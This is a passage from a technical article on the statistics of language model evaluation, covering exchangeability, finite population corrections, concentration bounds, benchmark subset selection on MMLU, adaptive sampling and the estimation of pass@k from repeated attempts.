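where D now refers to n + 1 outcomes. For 50 items from 10,000, this cuts the chance of a 10-point gap from 5% to less than one in 1,000. It also helps when the joint bound is weak. For the 200 predictions made during a run of 200 items from a bank of 500, the root-mean-square gap is at most 1.8 percentage points, although the bound on the joint distance is 0.26.

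These averages weight each record by its probability under the finite model, so they don't bound the error after an unusual record. Suppose a bank has 1,000 prompts, and a "pass" means that a prompt triggers some rare behaviour. The evaluator is almost certain that exactly one prompt does, and gives a probability of one in a million to 500 of them doing so. The matched infinite model replaces these two cases with a coin whose success rate is 1/1,000 and a fair coin. For the first three outcomes, the two models are within about 0.001 of each other. But suppose the first two prompts both trigger the behaviour. In the finite model this rules out a single trigger, so the next prompt triggers with probability 498/998, or 0.50. In the infinite model, the 1/1,000 coin can still produce two successes and remains four times as probable as the fair coin, so the prediction is 0.10.

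### The model that always says yes

The same thing happens with the earlier model that always says yes. The evaluator knows it will pass exactly 50 of the 100 shuffled yes/no questions. If it passes 28 of the first 40, it will pass 22 of the remaining 60, so the true probability that it passes the next question is 22/60, or about 0.37.

In the matched infinite model, the success rate has the same distribution as T/N, so here it is 0.5 with certainty. The results are flips of a fair coin, and the prediction stays at 0.50 whatever the evaluator has seen. With a uniform prior on θ instead, the rule of succession gives 29/42, or 0.69.

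| Passes in the first 40 | Chance of at least this many | True prediction | Matched infinite model | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 8% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 28 | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 40 | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

After 40 items, the matched infinite model is off by 3.2 percentage points on average and the uniform prior by 7.8. After 28 passes, they are off by 13 and 32 points, respectively. Each extra pass also raises the uniform prior's prediction but lowers the true one.

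However, a record of 28 passes should make the evaluator doubt that the model always says yes. Suppose the evaluator had been only 90% sure of this, and otherwise considered every total equally probable. The chance of exactly 28 passes is 0.08% if the model always says yes and 2.4% if not. After this record, the probability that the model always says yes falls to 22%, and the prediction for the next item is 0.62, much closer to the uniform prior's 0.69 than to 0.37. The finite model is worth using on such records only if the evaluator's knowledge of the total is very reliable, for example because a script produced the answers.

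### A guarantee for the uniform prior

The uniform prior gave the worst prediction of the three, but it comes with a guarantee that holds for every exchangeable model of N pass/fail outcomes. Write U for the joint distribution under the uniform prior. U gives each total from 0 to N a probability of 1/(N + 1). Like any other exchangeable model P, it divides the probability of each total equally among its arrangements. For a record x of all N results with T passes,

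$$P(x)=\frac{P(T)}{\binom{N}{T}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\binom{N}{T}}=(N+1)\,U(x)$$

Summing over the records in an event A gives P(A) ≤ (N + 1)U(A). If A depends only on the first n results, the factor is n + 1, because those results are themselves exchangeable.

No other fixed model has a smaller factor. Any model of N outcomes must give at least one total a probability of 1/(N + 1) or less, so an urn certain to have that total needs a factor of at least N + 1. Vovk proves a related inequality with a factor that grows only like √N and is 12.6 for 100 outcomes. The smaller factor is possible because Vovk compares each event with whichever coin makes it most probable, so the coin can change from event to event.

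The guarantee works in only one direction. An event that is rare enough under the uniform prior can't be common under any exchangeable model, but an event that is common under the uniform prior may be impossible under another exchangeable model. For example, with 100 yes/no questions, the probability that at least one answer is no is 100/101 under the uniform prior, but zero for a model that always says yes.

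Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to investigate if a certain pattern appears, and that pattern has a probability of one in 100,000 under the uniform prior. With a bank of 500 items, the chance of a false alarm is then at most about 0.5%, whichever exchangeable model is correct. The guarantee also covers intervals. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% for a bank of 100, the evaluator would need an interval with a nominal error rate of 5%/101, which is roughly 1.8 times as wide as the usual one. For a bank of 10,000, the interval would be about 2.3 times as wide as usual.

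When items are selected at random, the bank average usually doesn't need this guarantee. For the model that always answers yes, the ordinary 95% interval for the total, computed from 40 results with a uniform prior, misses the true value of 50 in only 2.4% of shuffles. The guarantee is more useful for events that nobody has analysed separately.

It also says something about every single record of the whole bank, including unlikely ones. Score each prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Adding the losses over the bank gives −log U(x) for the uniform prior and −log P(x) for the correct finite model, so

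$$\text{excess loss of the uniform prior}=\log\frac{P(x)}{U(x)}\le\log(N+1)$$

For 100 items the excess is at most 4.6 in total, or 0.046 per item, and for 10,000 items it is at most 0.0009 per item. The model that always predicts yes reaches the limit exactly, whatever the order of the items. An evaluator who uses the uniform prior for a whole bank therefore can't do much worse overall than one who uses the correct model, though single predictions can be far off.

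### An exact representation with negative weights

Instead of accepting an approximation, an evaluator could keep the coin-flip formula and allow negative weights. The first section gave weights of −1/2, 2 and −1/2 for the urn with one pass and one fail. They come from comparing the two ways of drawing. Draw two balls from that urn with replacement, and the result is two fails with probability 1/4, one of each with probability 1/2 and two passes with probability 1/4. In terms of whole distributions,

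$$\text{fair coin}=\tfrac14\,\text{(two fails)}+\tfrac12\,\text{(one of each)}+\tfrac14\,\text{(two passes)}$$

Solving for the urn with one pass and one fail gives twice the fair coin, minus half of a coin that always fails, minus half of a coin that always passes. Kerns and Székely use the same argument for larger urns. Drawing with replacement from any urn is an ordinary weighted average of draws without replacement from various urns. One can always solve these equations for the draws without replacement, and this step introduces the negative weights.

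Bayes' rule still gives the right answers with such weights. Suppose the first item passes. Multiplying each coin's weight by its success rate gives 0 for the coin that always fails, 1 for the fair coin and −1/2 for the coin that always passes. Dividing by their sum, 1/2, gives new weights of 0, 2 and −1. The predicted probability that the second item passes is then 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0, which is correct because the urn has no passes left.

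But the weights are valid only for the number of items they were made for. With three items, they would give three passes a probability of 2 × 1/8 − 1/2, or −1/4. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2023), in *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory and indistinguishability*, say that nobody uses the representation in practice because many signed weights that sum to 1 produce negative probabilities. The weights can also be large. The model that always says yes is certain to pass exactly 50 of the 100 items, but no coin has more than an 8.0% chance of giving exactly 50 passes in 100 flips. The absolute values of the model's weights must therefore add up to at least 1/0.0796, or about 12.6, so large positive and negative terms have to cancel.

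Claude Dellacherie and Paul-André Meyer published an early sketch of a proof in a textbook, where they remarked that "for us this result is a luxury, which we shall not use". It seems to be a luxury for an evaluator too, because the urn formula is just as exact and its weights are ordinary probabilities.

### Computing the error for one question

The general bounds cover every possible event, while an evaluator often has a single question in mind. Benavoli and colleagues compute the worst error for one question at a time. Their example uses rolls of a die. Choose two faces, a and b, and consider

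$$P(a,a)-P(a,b)+P(b,b)$$

For independent rolls of one die, this quantity equals θ_a² − θ_aθ_b + θ_b², where θ_a and θ_b are the probabilities of faces a and b. That expression is never negative, so the quantity cannot be negative for any mixture of dice. If the model covers just two exchangeable rolls, the quantity can be as low as −0.5, which happens when the rolls are certain to show one a and one b. If the two rolls belong to an exchangeable sequence of three, the minimum is −0.167, and it rises towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

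To find these minimums without handling negative weights, Benavoli and colleagues write the question as a polynomial in the θs. They then look for the largest constant that can be subtracted so that what remains is a combination, with no negative coefficients, of the products that represent complete records. This is a linear program, which standard software solves. (Their main interest is that a version of the same mathematics with complex numbers describes indistinguishable particles in quantum theory.)

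When exchangeability is the only assumption, the evaluator can use the even simpler method of calculating such a quantity for each urn and taking the minimum. This works because every exchangeable model is an average over urns, so the smallest value always occurs at a single urn. In the die example, the urn with exactly one a and exactly one b gives the minimum, −1/(N(N − 1)). That is −1/2 for two rolls, −1/6 for three and −1/30 for six.

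The same method works for a benchmark. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often two items chosen at random have the same result. For a mixture of coins, the probability is at least 1/2. In a bank of 100 items, it is lowest when half the results are passes and half are fails, at 49/99, or about 0.495. Replacing the finite model with a mixture of coins therefore understates the possible disagreement between two items by at most about half a percentage point, while the 1980 bound for two items out of 100 allows an error of 4 points.

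Some bounds are the same at every length. For example, the smallest possible value of P(a,a) + P(b,b) is always zero, because the two faces might never come up.

### Predicting items when their average is known

An evaluator may know the average for the whole bank before seeing any individual result, for instance because a developer has published it. Polson and Zantedeschi study prediction in this situation by starting from a mixture of independent draws for N outcomes and conditioning on their average lying in a narrow window around the known value.

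Conditioning on the known average shifts the mixture's weights towards distributions that make that average likely. It also changes the distribution of a single outcome within each component. As N grows, that distribution approaches the one closest to the original in relative entropy among those with the required average. This change within components disappears in the limit if the prior includes distributions with the required average, because the weights concentrate on them, but it remains if the prior rules them out.

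In the simplest example, the evaluator is certain that every item is a coin flip with a success rate of 20%, and then learns that the average over the N items is about 80%. In a large bank, each item then passes with a probability of about 80%. This applies to any item in the set whose average is known, whether it comes early or late, and even if somebody has already run it and kept the result hidden. For a new item outside that set, the evaluator would still predict 20%, because learning the average doesn't change a success rate the evaluator was already certain of.

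With more than two categories, the average alone doesn't determine the distribution. Suppose answers score 0, 1 or 2 points and the evaluator starts by giving each score a probability of 1/3. If the published average is 1.5, then in the distribution with that average closest to the starting one, each score is about 2.3 times as likely as the score one point lower. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 points become 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6%.

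These results are for a few items in a very large bank. Polson and Zantedeschi also give a bound for finite N, but it contains an unspecified constant and is loose. With the settings they suggest, one of its terms is 2.6 for 50 pass/fail items from a bank of 10,000, although the distance can't exceed 1. They note that sharper results exist for exact averages. Their finite models also aren't consistent across bank sizes. If a bank of 100 items is known to contain exactly 50 passes, removing a random item leaves 49 or 50 passes among 99, so the smaller bank's average is no longer known exactly.

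For pass/fail items with an exactly known total, the evaluator can count the passes among the remaining items. Suppose a developer reports that a model passed 400 of 500 items, and releases the results of that run for a random 200 of them, which include 170 passes. A count that high or higher would occur in about 1.5% of random selections. The other 300 items contain 230 passes, so the next one passes with probability 0.77. The large-bank approximation gives 0.80, and a uniform prior without the published total gives 0.85.

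## Choosing how many items of a fixed bank to run

Running a whole benchmark can be expensive. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a cost of $9,337 in API credits for testing a single model on HELM, a major benchmark suite. An evaluator who only wants the score on the full bank can estimate it from a random subset of the items, but needs to know how far off the estimate may be.

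### The finite population correction

Suppose each item has one fixed result, and let σ² be the variance of these results across the bank. In draws without replacement, any two results have covariance −σ²/(N − 1), so the variance of the subset's average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X_n)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left(n\sigma^2-\frac{n(n-1)\,\sigma^2}{N-1}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

The mean of n independent draws would have variance σ²/n. The second fraction is the finite population correction, which is close to the earlier 1 − n/N when the bank is large. The evaluator multiplies the usual standard error by the square root of this correction. Running a tenth of the bank lowers the standard error by 5%, and running half lowers it by 29%.

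The next table shows how many items an evaluator needs to run for a 95% margin of error of ±2 percentage points, assuming a pass rate of 50%, which requires the most items.

| Bank size | Items needed | Share of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 414 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 1,092 | 55% |
| 14,042 | 2,051 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 2,345 | 2% |
| Unlimited | 2,401 | |

Sampling therefore saves a lot on a benchmark the size of MMLU, with its 14,042 questions, and very little on one with 500 items.

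Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) applied the correction in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, which examines at what point longer runs stop helping an agent. They ran 189 of 1,909 search tasks at five limits on context length, so the correction narrowed their error bars by about 5%. The accuracy of the model Qwen3-235B rose significantly at each step up to 112,000 tokens, but not at the last step to 128,000.

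Strictly, the correction is too generous in this case. Their target is the agent's average probability of success over all the tasks, so the correction should shrink only the variance between items and not the answer variance. In the earlier notation, with k attempts per item, pass probabilities x and answer variances σᵢ²,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})\approx\frac1n\left(\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{k}\right)$$

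If the pass probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, running half the bank's items once each gives a standard error 9% lower than the infinite-population formula gives. Applying the finite population correction to all the variance, as if each item's result were fixed, would wrongly put the reduction at 29%. At a tenth of the bank the figures are 2% and 5%, so the mistake hardly matters.

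### Serfling's and Barber's inequalities

The usual margin of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the subset's average is roughly normally distributed. In 1974, Robert Serfling proved a bound that holds for any sample size and any bank. For pass/fail results, the probability that the subset's score exceeds the bank's score by t or more is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{1-(n-1)/N}\right)$$

The same bound applies to falling short by t. Allowing a probability of 2.5% on each side and solving for t gives a guaranteed 95% margin:

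$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N}\right)}$$

For 5,000 MMLU questions, Serfling's bound guarantees a margin of 1.54 points, whereas the normal approximation gives 1.11 points at a pass rate of 50%. An evaluator who relies on the approximation could reach 1.54 points with about 3,140 questions, so the guarantee requires roughly 1,860 more. The difference is larger when the pass rate is far from 50%, because Serfling's bound doesn't use the pass rate. At 90%, the normal margin for 5,000 questions falls to 0.67 points, while the guaranteed margin is still 1.54.

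Rina Foygel Barber's 2024 inequality covers weighted sums. As Lin and colleagues restate it for outcomes between 0 and 1, any N exchangeable outcomes and any fixed weights wᵢ satisfy

$$P\left(\Big|\sum_i w_i(X_i-\bar X_N)\Big|\ge t\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{(1+\varepsilon_N)\sum_i w_i^2}\right)$$

Here ε_N is small and shrinks roughly like (log N)/N. The weights belong to positions in the running order, so the inequality can test for drift. In the earlier example, a model passes 35 of the first 50 items and 20 of the last 50. With weights of 1/50 for the first half and −1/50 for the second, the weighted sum is 0.3, and the inequality bounds the probability of a gap this large at 2.7%. The exact probability is about 0.5%, so the bound is conservative but still tight enough to detect the drift.

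### Why the latent term cancels

Lin and colleagues start from infinite exchangeability instead. Before the run, the evaluator doesn't know θ, the long-run success rate. The score can then differ from its expected value for two reasons:

$$\bar X_n-E[\theta]=(\bar X_n-\theta)+(\theta-E[\theta])$$

The first difference, the sampling fluctuation, shrinks as the evaluator runs more items, but the second, the latent fluctuation, does not. In one of their examples, θ has a Beta(50, 50) distribution and the evaluator runs 2,000 items. Their bound gives a 95% margin of 3.0 points for the sampling fluctuation alone and 13.9 points for both together.

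Now compare the subset with its own bank. In the difference between the two averages, each item run has coefficient 1/n − 1/N and each other item has coefficient −1/N:

$$\bar X_n-\bar X_N=\sum_{i=1}^N a_iX_i,\qquad \sum_i a_i=0,\qquad \sum_i a_i^2=\frac{N-n}{nN}$$

Given θ, every item has expected value θ, so the expected difference is θ times the sum of the coefficients, which is zero. A high θ raises the subset's score and the bank's score equally. Only the sampling fluctuation remains, and a standard inequality for independent outcomes bounds it:

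$$P\big(|\bar X_n-\bar X_N|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2\,nN}{N-n}\right)$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% for 5,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{14{,}042-5{,}000}{2\times5{,}000\times14{,}042}\,\ln 40}\approx 0.0154$$

This is the 1.54 points that Lin and colleagues report. Serfling's inequality gives the same figure to two decimals without assuming that the bank could continue without end. Barber's inequality does too, if the evaluator uses the coefficients aᵢ as weights. With weights of 1/n on the items run and zero on the rest, it gives a looser bound of 1.92 points, because that version doesn't use the overlap between the subset and the bank. Infinite exchangeability therefore adds almost nothing to the guarantee for a random subset, and the evaluator can rely on the shuffle alone.

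The latent term also cancels for new items that share the same θ. If the supply of such items is unlimited, the margin after running 5,000 is 1.92 points. The term remains when the new items may have a different θ, as questions on new subjects would.

### Six models on MMLU

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models, three from Google's Gemma family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on all 14,042 questions. They took each model's most probable answer letter as its answer, so each question has one fixed result and the finite population correction applies in full.

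A split-half check tested whether an exchangeable model with subjects grouped into four broad domains was reasonable. Each subject's questions were randomly split into two halves, and the two sets of subject scores were correlated within each domain. Averaged over 500 splits, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, so subjects that were hard for a model in one half were usually hard in the other. Drawing without replacement makes a subject's two half-scores slightly negatively related, which makes the positive correlations more convincing.

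They also subtracted each model's average and checked which subjects were relatively easy for the same models. This showed some structure within the domains. However, the result is based on only six models, and a domain such as STEM combines subjects as different as college biology and college mathematics.

These checks are good evidence that subjects differ in difficulty for a given model, but they provide little evidence about extendibility, because a list of 57 subjects that nobody could extend would give the same correlations.

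Differences between subjects matter a lot for claims about new subjects. The next table gives margins for the average of the 57 subject scores. Its last column treats the subjects as a sample from a larger population within the same four domains.

| Model | Average over subjects | Lowest and highest subject | 95% margin if all questions were independent (points) | 95% margin with subjects as draws (points) |
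|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 24.6%–64.6% | 0.82 | 3.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 22.1%–81.2% | 0.83 | 4.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 26.5%–87.2% | 0.82 | 5.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 33.6%–82.9% | 0.82 | 4.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 39.0%–95.3% | 0.75 | 5.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 45.0%–93.8% | 0.72 | 4.70 |

All these margins assume that every item in the bank is run, so there is no error in estimating the score on the bank itself. The larger margins come from a Beta distribution fitted to the subject scores in each domain. They don't include the uncertainty in that fit, although the bound itself is conservative.

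For random subsets, the guarantee held easily:

| Questions run | Guaranteed 95% margin (points) | Actual 95% error, worst of six models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.51 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.14 | 2.99 |
| 2,000 | 2.81 | 2.03 |
| 5,000 | 1.54 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The error exceeded the guaranteed margin in at most 0.7% of subsets, while the guarantee allows 5%. The worst error at 5,000 questions equals the normal approximation's prediction.

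The guarantee is much looser for the gap between two models on the same questions. The difference on one question can be −1, 0 or 1, which doubles the range and raises the margin for 5,000 questions to 3.08 points. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, the normal approximation gives a margin of at most 1.0 point.

A subset large enough for the overall score may be too small for the subject scores. Five thousand random MMLU questions include about 88 from an average subject, so that subject's score has a margin of error of around 8 points. Kawano and colleagues address this by pulling imprecise scores towards values predicted from the other categories. This improved the estimates and the intervals in their two test datasets.

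### Selecting a subset in advance

*Benchmark compression* means picking a small subset of a benchmark's items once and using it for every model. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares several compression methods on 70 benchmarks. The table gives the average absolute error in points when the subset is a tenth of the benchmark.

| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks |
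|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| BestRand | 2.67 | 2.61 | 4.82 |
| ZipBench | 3.03 | 3.28 | 5.53 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 3.26 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| Anchor Points | 6.78 | 6.66 | 7.84 |

Random selection does about as well as most methods designed to beat it. The exception is BestRand, which Ling and colleagues propose. It draws a random pool of items and runs a few cheap "probe" models on them. It then draws many random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages over the whole pool.

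BestRand is meant to avoid random subsets that are unusually easy or hard. Such a subset shifts the scores of all models in the same direction, because models tend to fail on the same items. Suppose 20 models each have a standard error of 4.3 points from the choice of subset. If their errors were uncorrelated, the average error across the models would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. With a correlation of 0.3 between models, the standard deviation is about 2.5 points, and adding more models barely reduces it.

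Ling and colleagues therefore call random selection unstable. But when an evaluator tests one model, the error is still approximately normal, with the usual corrected standard error, so the ordinary error bar already accounts for an unlucky selection of items. A shift that affects all models equally does not change their ranking.

On text benchmarks, BestRand with 10% of the items has about the same error as random selection with 13.5%. It therefore needs about a quarter fewer items, though running the probes offsets some of that saving. BestRand's subset is not a simple random draw, but Serfling's inequality can still bound its error if the margin holds for all the candidate subsets at once. With subsets of 5,000 MMLU questions, the guaranteed margin grows from 1.54 points for a single random subset to 2.31 points for the best of 100 candidates.

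### Selecting questions during the run

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, choose each question in light of the answers so far. Their method uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's chance of passing each question, and favours questions whose result is uncertain or would improve the predictions. After each question, it computes

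$$\phi_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat p_j+\frac{z_I-\hat p_I}{N\,q_t(I)}$$

where p̂ⱼ is the predicted chance of passing question j, I is the question selected, z_I is its result and q_t(I) is the probability with which the method selected it. The final estimate is the average of these values. The first term is the predicted score on the bank. The second corrects it, and dividing by the selection probability makes the correction right on average even if the predictions are bad.

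Wu and colleagues used the results of about 2,200 older models to evaluate 2,200 newer ones on two banks of 12,032 and 9,574 questions. With a complete history, their intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. About 95% of their intervals contained the true score.

Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. The paper's version of uniform sampling includes each question independently, so the sample size varies by chance, but the estimate divides the number of passes by the planned size. The estimate's variance is proportional to p, the model's accuracy, whereas with a random subset of fixed size it is proportional to p(1 − p). At 50% accuracy, the baseline therefore has twice the variance of a fixed-size subset, and a fivefold gain over the baseline is a gain of about two and a half times over the subset. The paper's strongest baselines,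 which also used earlier results, needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as the new method.

The method also selects questions with replacement, so it can run the same question twice. Even with equal probabilities, a budget of 25% of the bank would cover only about 22% of it. Wu and colleagues tried excluding questions they had already run, but at moderate and large budgets the intervals then missed the true score far too often. Suppose one question has a selection probability of 0.5 and two others have 0.25 each. Once the first is excluded, each of the others has a probability of 0.5, so a formula that still divides by 0.25 gives their prediction errors twice the correct weight.

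*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, October 2026) fixed this with a new estimator. It uses the results of questions already run, predicts only the others, and divides by the probability of selection among those that remain. It was more efficient than the earlier version on both question banks.

The same paper gives intervals for a super-population as well. If V is the variance of the estimate for the bank and τ² is the variance of a single result in the super-population, then

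$$\text{variance for the super-population}=V+\frac{\tau^2}{N}$$

The added term, τ²/N, is the variance of the bank's average when the bank is treated as N independent draws. For a simple random subset, V is τ²(1/n − 1/N), so the total is τ²/n and the finite population correction cancels out. Careful selection can reduce V but not the added term. For 12,032 questions and 50% accuracy, that term alone gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points.

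*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) also covers both targets. Its method keeps unequal selection probabilities but fixes the sample size, in effect by redrawing until the sample has exactly n items. In a simulation with equal probabilities and a nonzero mean, fixing the size cut the typical error by 26%. The paper's real datasets are mostly surveys and census records, and none are language model benchmarks.

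### Where random selection is enough

For one model and a large bank, a random subset is usually enough, and the evaluator can calculate its error bar in advance. The same holds for a new benchmark. When Wu and colleagues tried their method on GPQA without earlier results on that benchmark to fit its predictions, it was at most 1.32 times as efficient as their uniform baseline. An ordinary random subset of fixed size would match that efficiency for any model that does at least as well as guessing on GPQA's four-option questions.

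Yauney and others, cited by Kawano and colleagues, found that reliably ranking two models of similar accuracy takes a subset so large that random selection is competitive with other methods.

Adaptive selection is more attractive for an organisation that tests hundreds of model versions on the same bank and keeps the results, but it still needs reasonably good predictions. Skalnes and Oberst estimated approval of Donald Trump in a survey, using a deliberately distorted predictor that put approval at 65% when the true figure was 30%. The error of their adaptive design was 86% larger than that of simple random sampling.

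The evaluator has to know each item's probability of being selected, whatever the method. Kawano and colleagues simulated a sample of conversations in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be graded as the others. Treating this sample as random biased the satisfaction scores, and a larger sample did not reduce the bias.

Rare outcomes are the hardest case for adaptive selection. In a set of 142,404 card transactions with 223 frauds, Wu and colleagues found that their nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 64.6% of the time at the smallest budget, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. The initial predictor gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the method could easily miss them, even though finding just one would have raised the estimate a lot. An evaluator looking for rare dangerous behaviour with a predictor trained on earlier models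 could have the same problem.

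## Predicting success over repeated attempts at the same item

An item bank is finite, but an evaluator can always run the same item again. If the settings stay fixed and each attempt starts afresh, the results are infinitely exchangeable, because the order of the attempts carries no information and the total number of passes is not fixed in advance. In this section, θ is the model's success rate on one item, written xᵢ in the earlier formulas. This rate is less speculative than a success rate over a super-population, because it is determined by the model, its settings and the grader.

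Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. It suits coding tasks, where a programmer can test several programs and keep one that works. It also matters for safety, because someone whose harmful request fails can send it again. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that success rates in both cases can climb to nearly 100% with enough attempts. Measuring pass@k directly takes a lot of compute when k is large, so evaluators try to predict it from fewer attempts.

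### What can go wrong with repeated attempts

The success rate depends on the whole setup, not only the model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) holds the model, the software that runs it and its environment fixed. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) adds that changing the program that extracts or scores the answers also changes the rate.

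Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, can store a model's answers and return them when the same request comes again. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, the software normally distinguishes requests by the number of the attempt, so each attempt gets its own answer. If a user switches this off, ten attempts at an item would produce one answer and nine copies of it. The ten results would still be infinitely exchangeable, with θ equal to 0 or 1, so a test for drift would not detect the problem, but θ would describe the stored answer instead of the model. Even with the default setting, an evaluator who turns caching on and repeats a run within a week gets the old answers back.

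Memory between attempts breaks exchangeability, because an agent that finds its notes or half-finished files from an earlier attempt has a different chance of success the next time. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that learn from failed attempts, such as repairing code after seeing error messages or rewriting a jailbreak prompt after a refusal.

A provider can also update a model during an evaluation. The model name a user requests is often an alias that points to different versions over time, so UK AISI recommends requesting an explicit version. If the version changes after the fifth of ten attempts, the results are at best partially exchangeable, and only the last five directly measure the new version's success rate.

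*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a different mistake, in which evaluators enter the number of test cases for one program as the number of attempts. A program that passes nine of its ten tests is one attempt, and it probably counts as a failure.

### Three estimates from ten attempts

Suppose a model attempts an item r = 10 times and passes once, so s = 1. What is the probability that at least one of k = 5 attempts passes? The usual answer comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It is the probability that five different attempts, drawn at random from the ten on record, include a pass:

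$$1-\frac{\binom{r-s}{k}}{\binom{r}{k}}=1-\frac{\binom{9}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=0.50$$

This is the urn formula, with attempts as the balls. The plug-in estimate instead treats the observed rate of 10% as if it were θ, which amounts to drawing with replacement:

$$1-\left(1-\frac sr\right)^k=1-0.9^5\approx0.41$$

A Bayesian averages over the values θ might have. With a uniform prior, the posterior after one pass in ten is Beta(2, 10), and the probability of five further failures is a chain of predictions from the rule of succession:

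$$1-\frac{10}{12}\cdot\frac{11}{13}\cdot\frac{12}{14}\cdot\frac{13}{15}\cdot\frac{14}{16}\approx0.54$$

Each factor is larger than the one before, because every further failure is evidence that θ is low.

| Attempts (k) | Standard estimate | Plug-in | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 20 | none | 0.88 | 0.88 |
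| 100 | none | 0.99997 | 0.991 |

The standard estimate only works up to k = r, the number of attempts run, because it requires drawing k different attempts from those r. With ten attempts, the estimate is already very crude at k = 10, where it is 1 if any attempt passed and 0 otherwise.

The plug-in has no such limit, but it is too low on average. Drawing with replacement can pick the same failure twice, which wastes an attempt. In mathematical terms, (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random variation in the observed rate raises the average estimated chance of failure. If θ is exactly 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.41, but over many sets of ten attempts the plug-in averages only 0.35. (The plug-in happens to be right after exactly one pass. The shortfall comes from the other records, especially the 35% with no pass, for which the plug-in gives 0.)

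The standard estimate averages 0.41, the correct value, and this result requires only finite exchangeability. Any five of ten exchangeable attempts have the same joint distribution as the first five, so the average of the estimate over all possible records equals the probability of at least one pass in five attempts. Singh and Singh note that finite exchangeability isn't enough to justify treating the attempts as independent given θ.

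For a single item with θ = 0.1, the plug-in's bias of six points hardly matters because the noise is much larger. The standard estimate has a standard deviation of about 33 points and the plug-in about 29. After one pass in ten attempts, the Bayesian 95% interval for pass@5 is 11% to 93%. Averaging over 1,000 such items reduces the noise to about one point but leaves the plug-in's bias at six. Milletarì and Kundu, who derive exact variances for these estimators, warn that a smaller standard error does not make the plug-in more accurate.

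The same reasoning applies to pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, except that the plug-in estimate is now too high on average. After nine passes in ten attempts, the three estimates for k = 5 are 0.50, 0.59 (the plug-in) and 0.46.

### From one item to a benchmark

For a benchmark, the evaluator computes pass@k for each item and then averages the results. Computing pass@k from the average pass rate instead can give a very wrong answer. If a model always passes half the items and never passes the others, its pass@5 is 50%, but the average rate gives 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

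A Bayesian also has to decide how the items are related. With 1,000 questions, the separate uniform priors in *Don't Pass@k* make it nearly certain before the run that the average success rate is close to 50%, because the average of 1,000 independent uniform variables has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. For pass@k on a whole dataset, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a hierarchical model in which the questions share an unknown average difficulty.

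*Don't Pass@k* proposes ranking models by the posterior mean of their success rate instead of by pass@k. With a uniform prior, this produces the same ranking as average accuracy. In tests with eleven models, the ranking settled after about 27 attempts per question on one mathematics competition and 44 on another, compared with about 48 and 70 for pass@k. However, both methods were judged against the ranking by average accuracy after 80 attempts, so pass@k may have done worse partly because it measures something else.

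Milletarì and Kundu report that reinforcement learning raised the average pass rate of Qwen-3.8-27b by 4 to 15 points in five simulated business settings. But the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and at pass@20 the original and retrained models were almost indistinguishable. Training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

### Predicting beyond the recorded attempts

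Choose an item at random and attempt it repeatedly. The results are infinitely exchangeable, and their directing measure is the distribution F of success rates across items. The benchmark's pass@k is then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\int_0^1(1-\theta)^k\,dF(\theta)$$

Singh and Singh ask what r attempts per item can reveal about this integral. The number of passes per item determines the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θʳ, but nothing else about F. Since expanding (1 − θ)^k gives powers up to θᵏ, the data determine pass@k for k up to r. For larger k, the answer generally depends on assumptions about F, however many items the evaluator runs.

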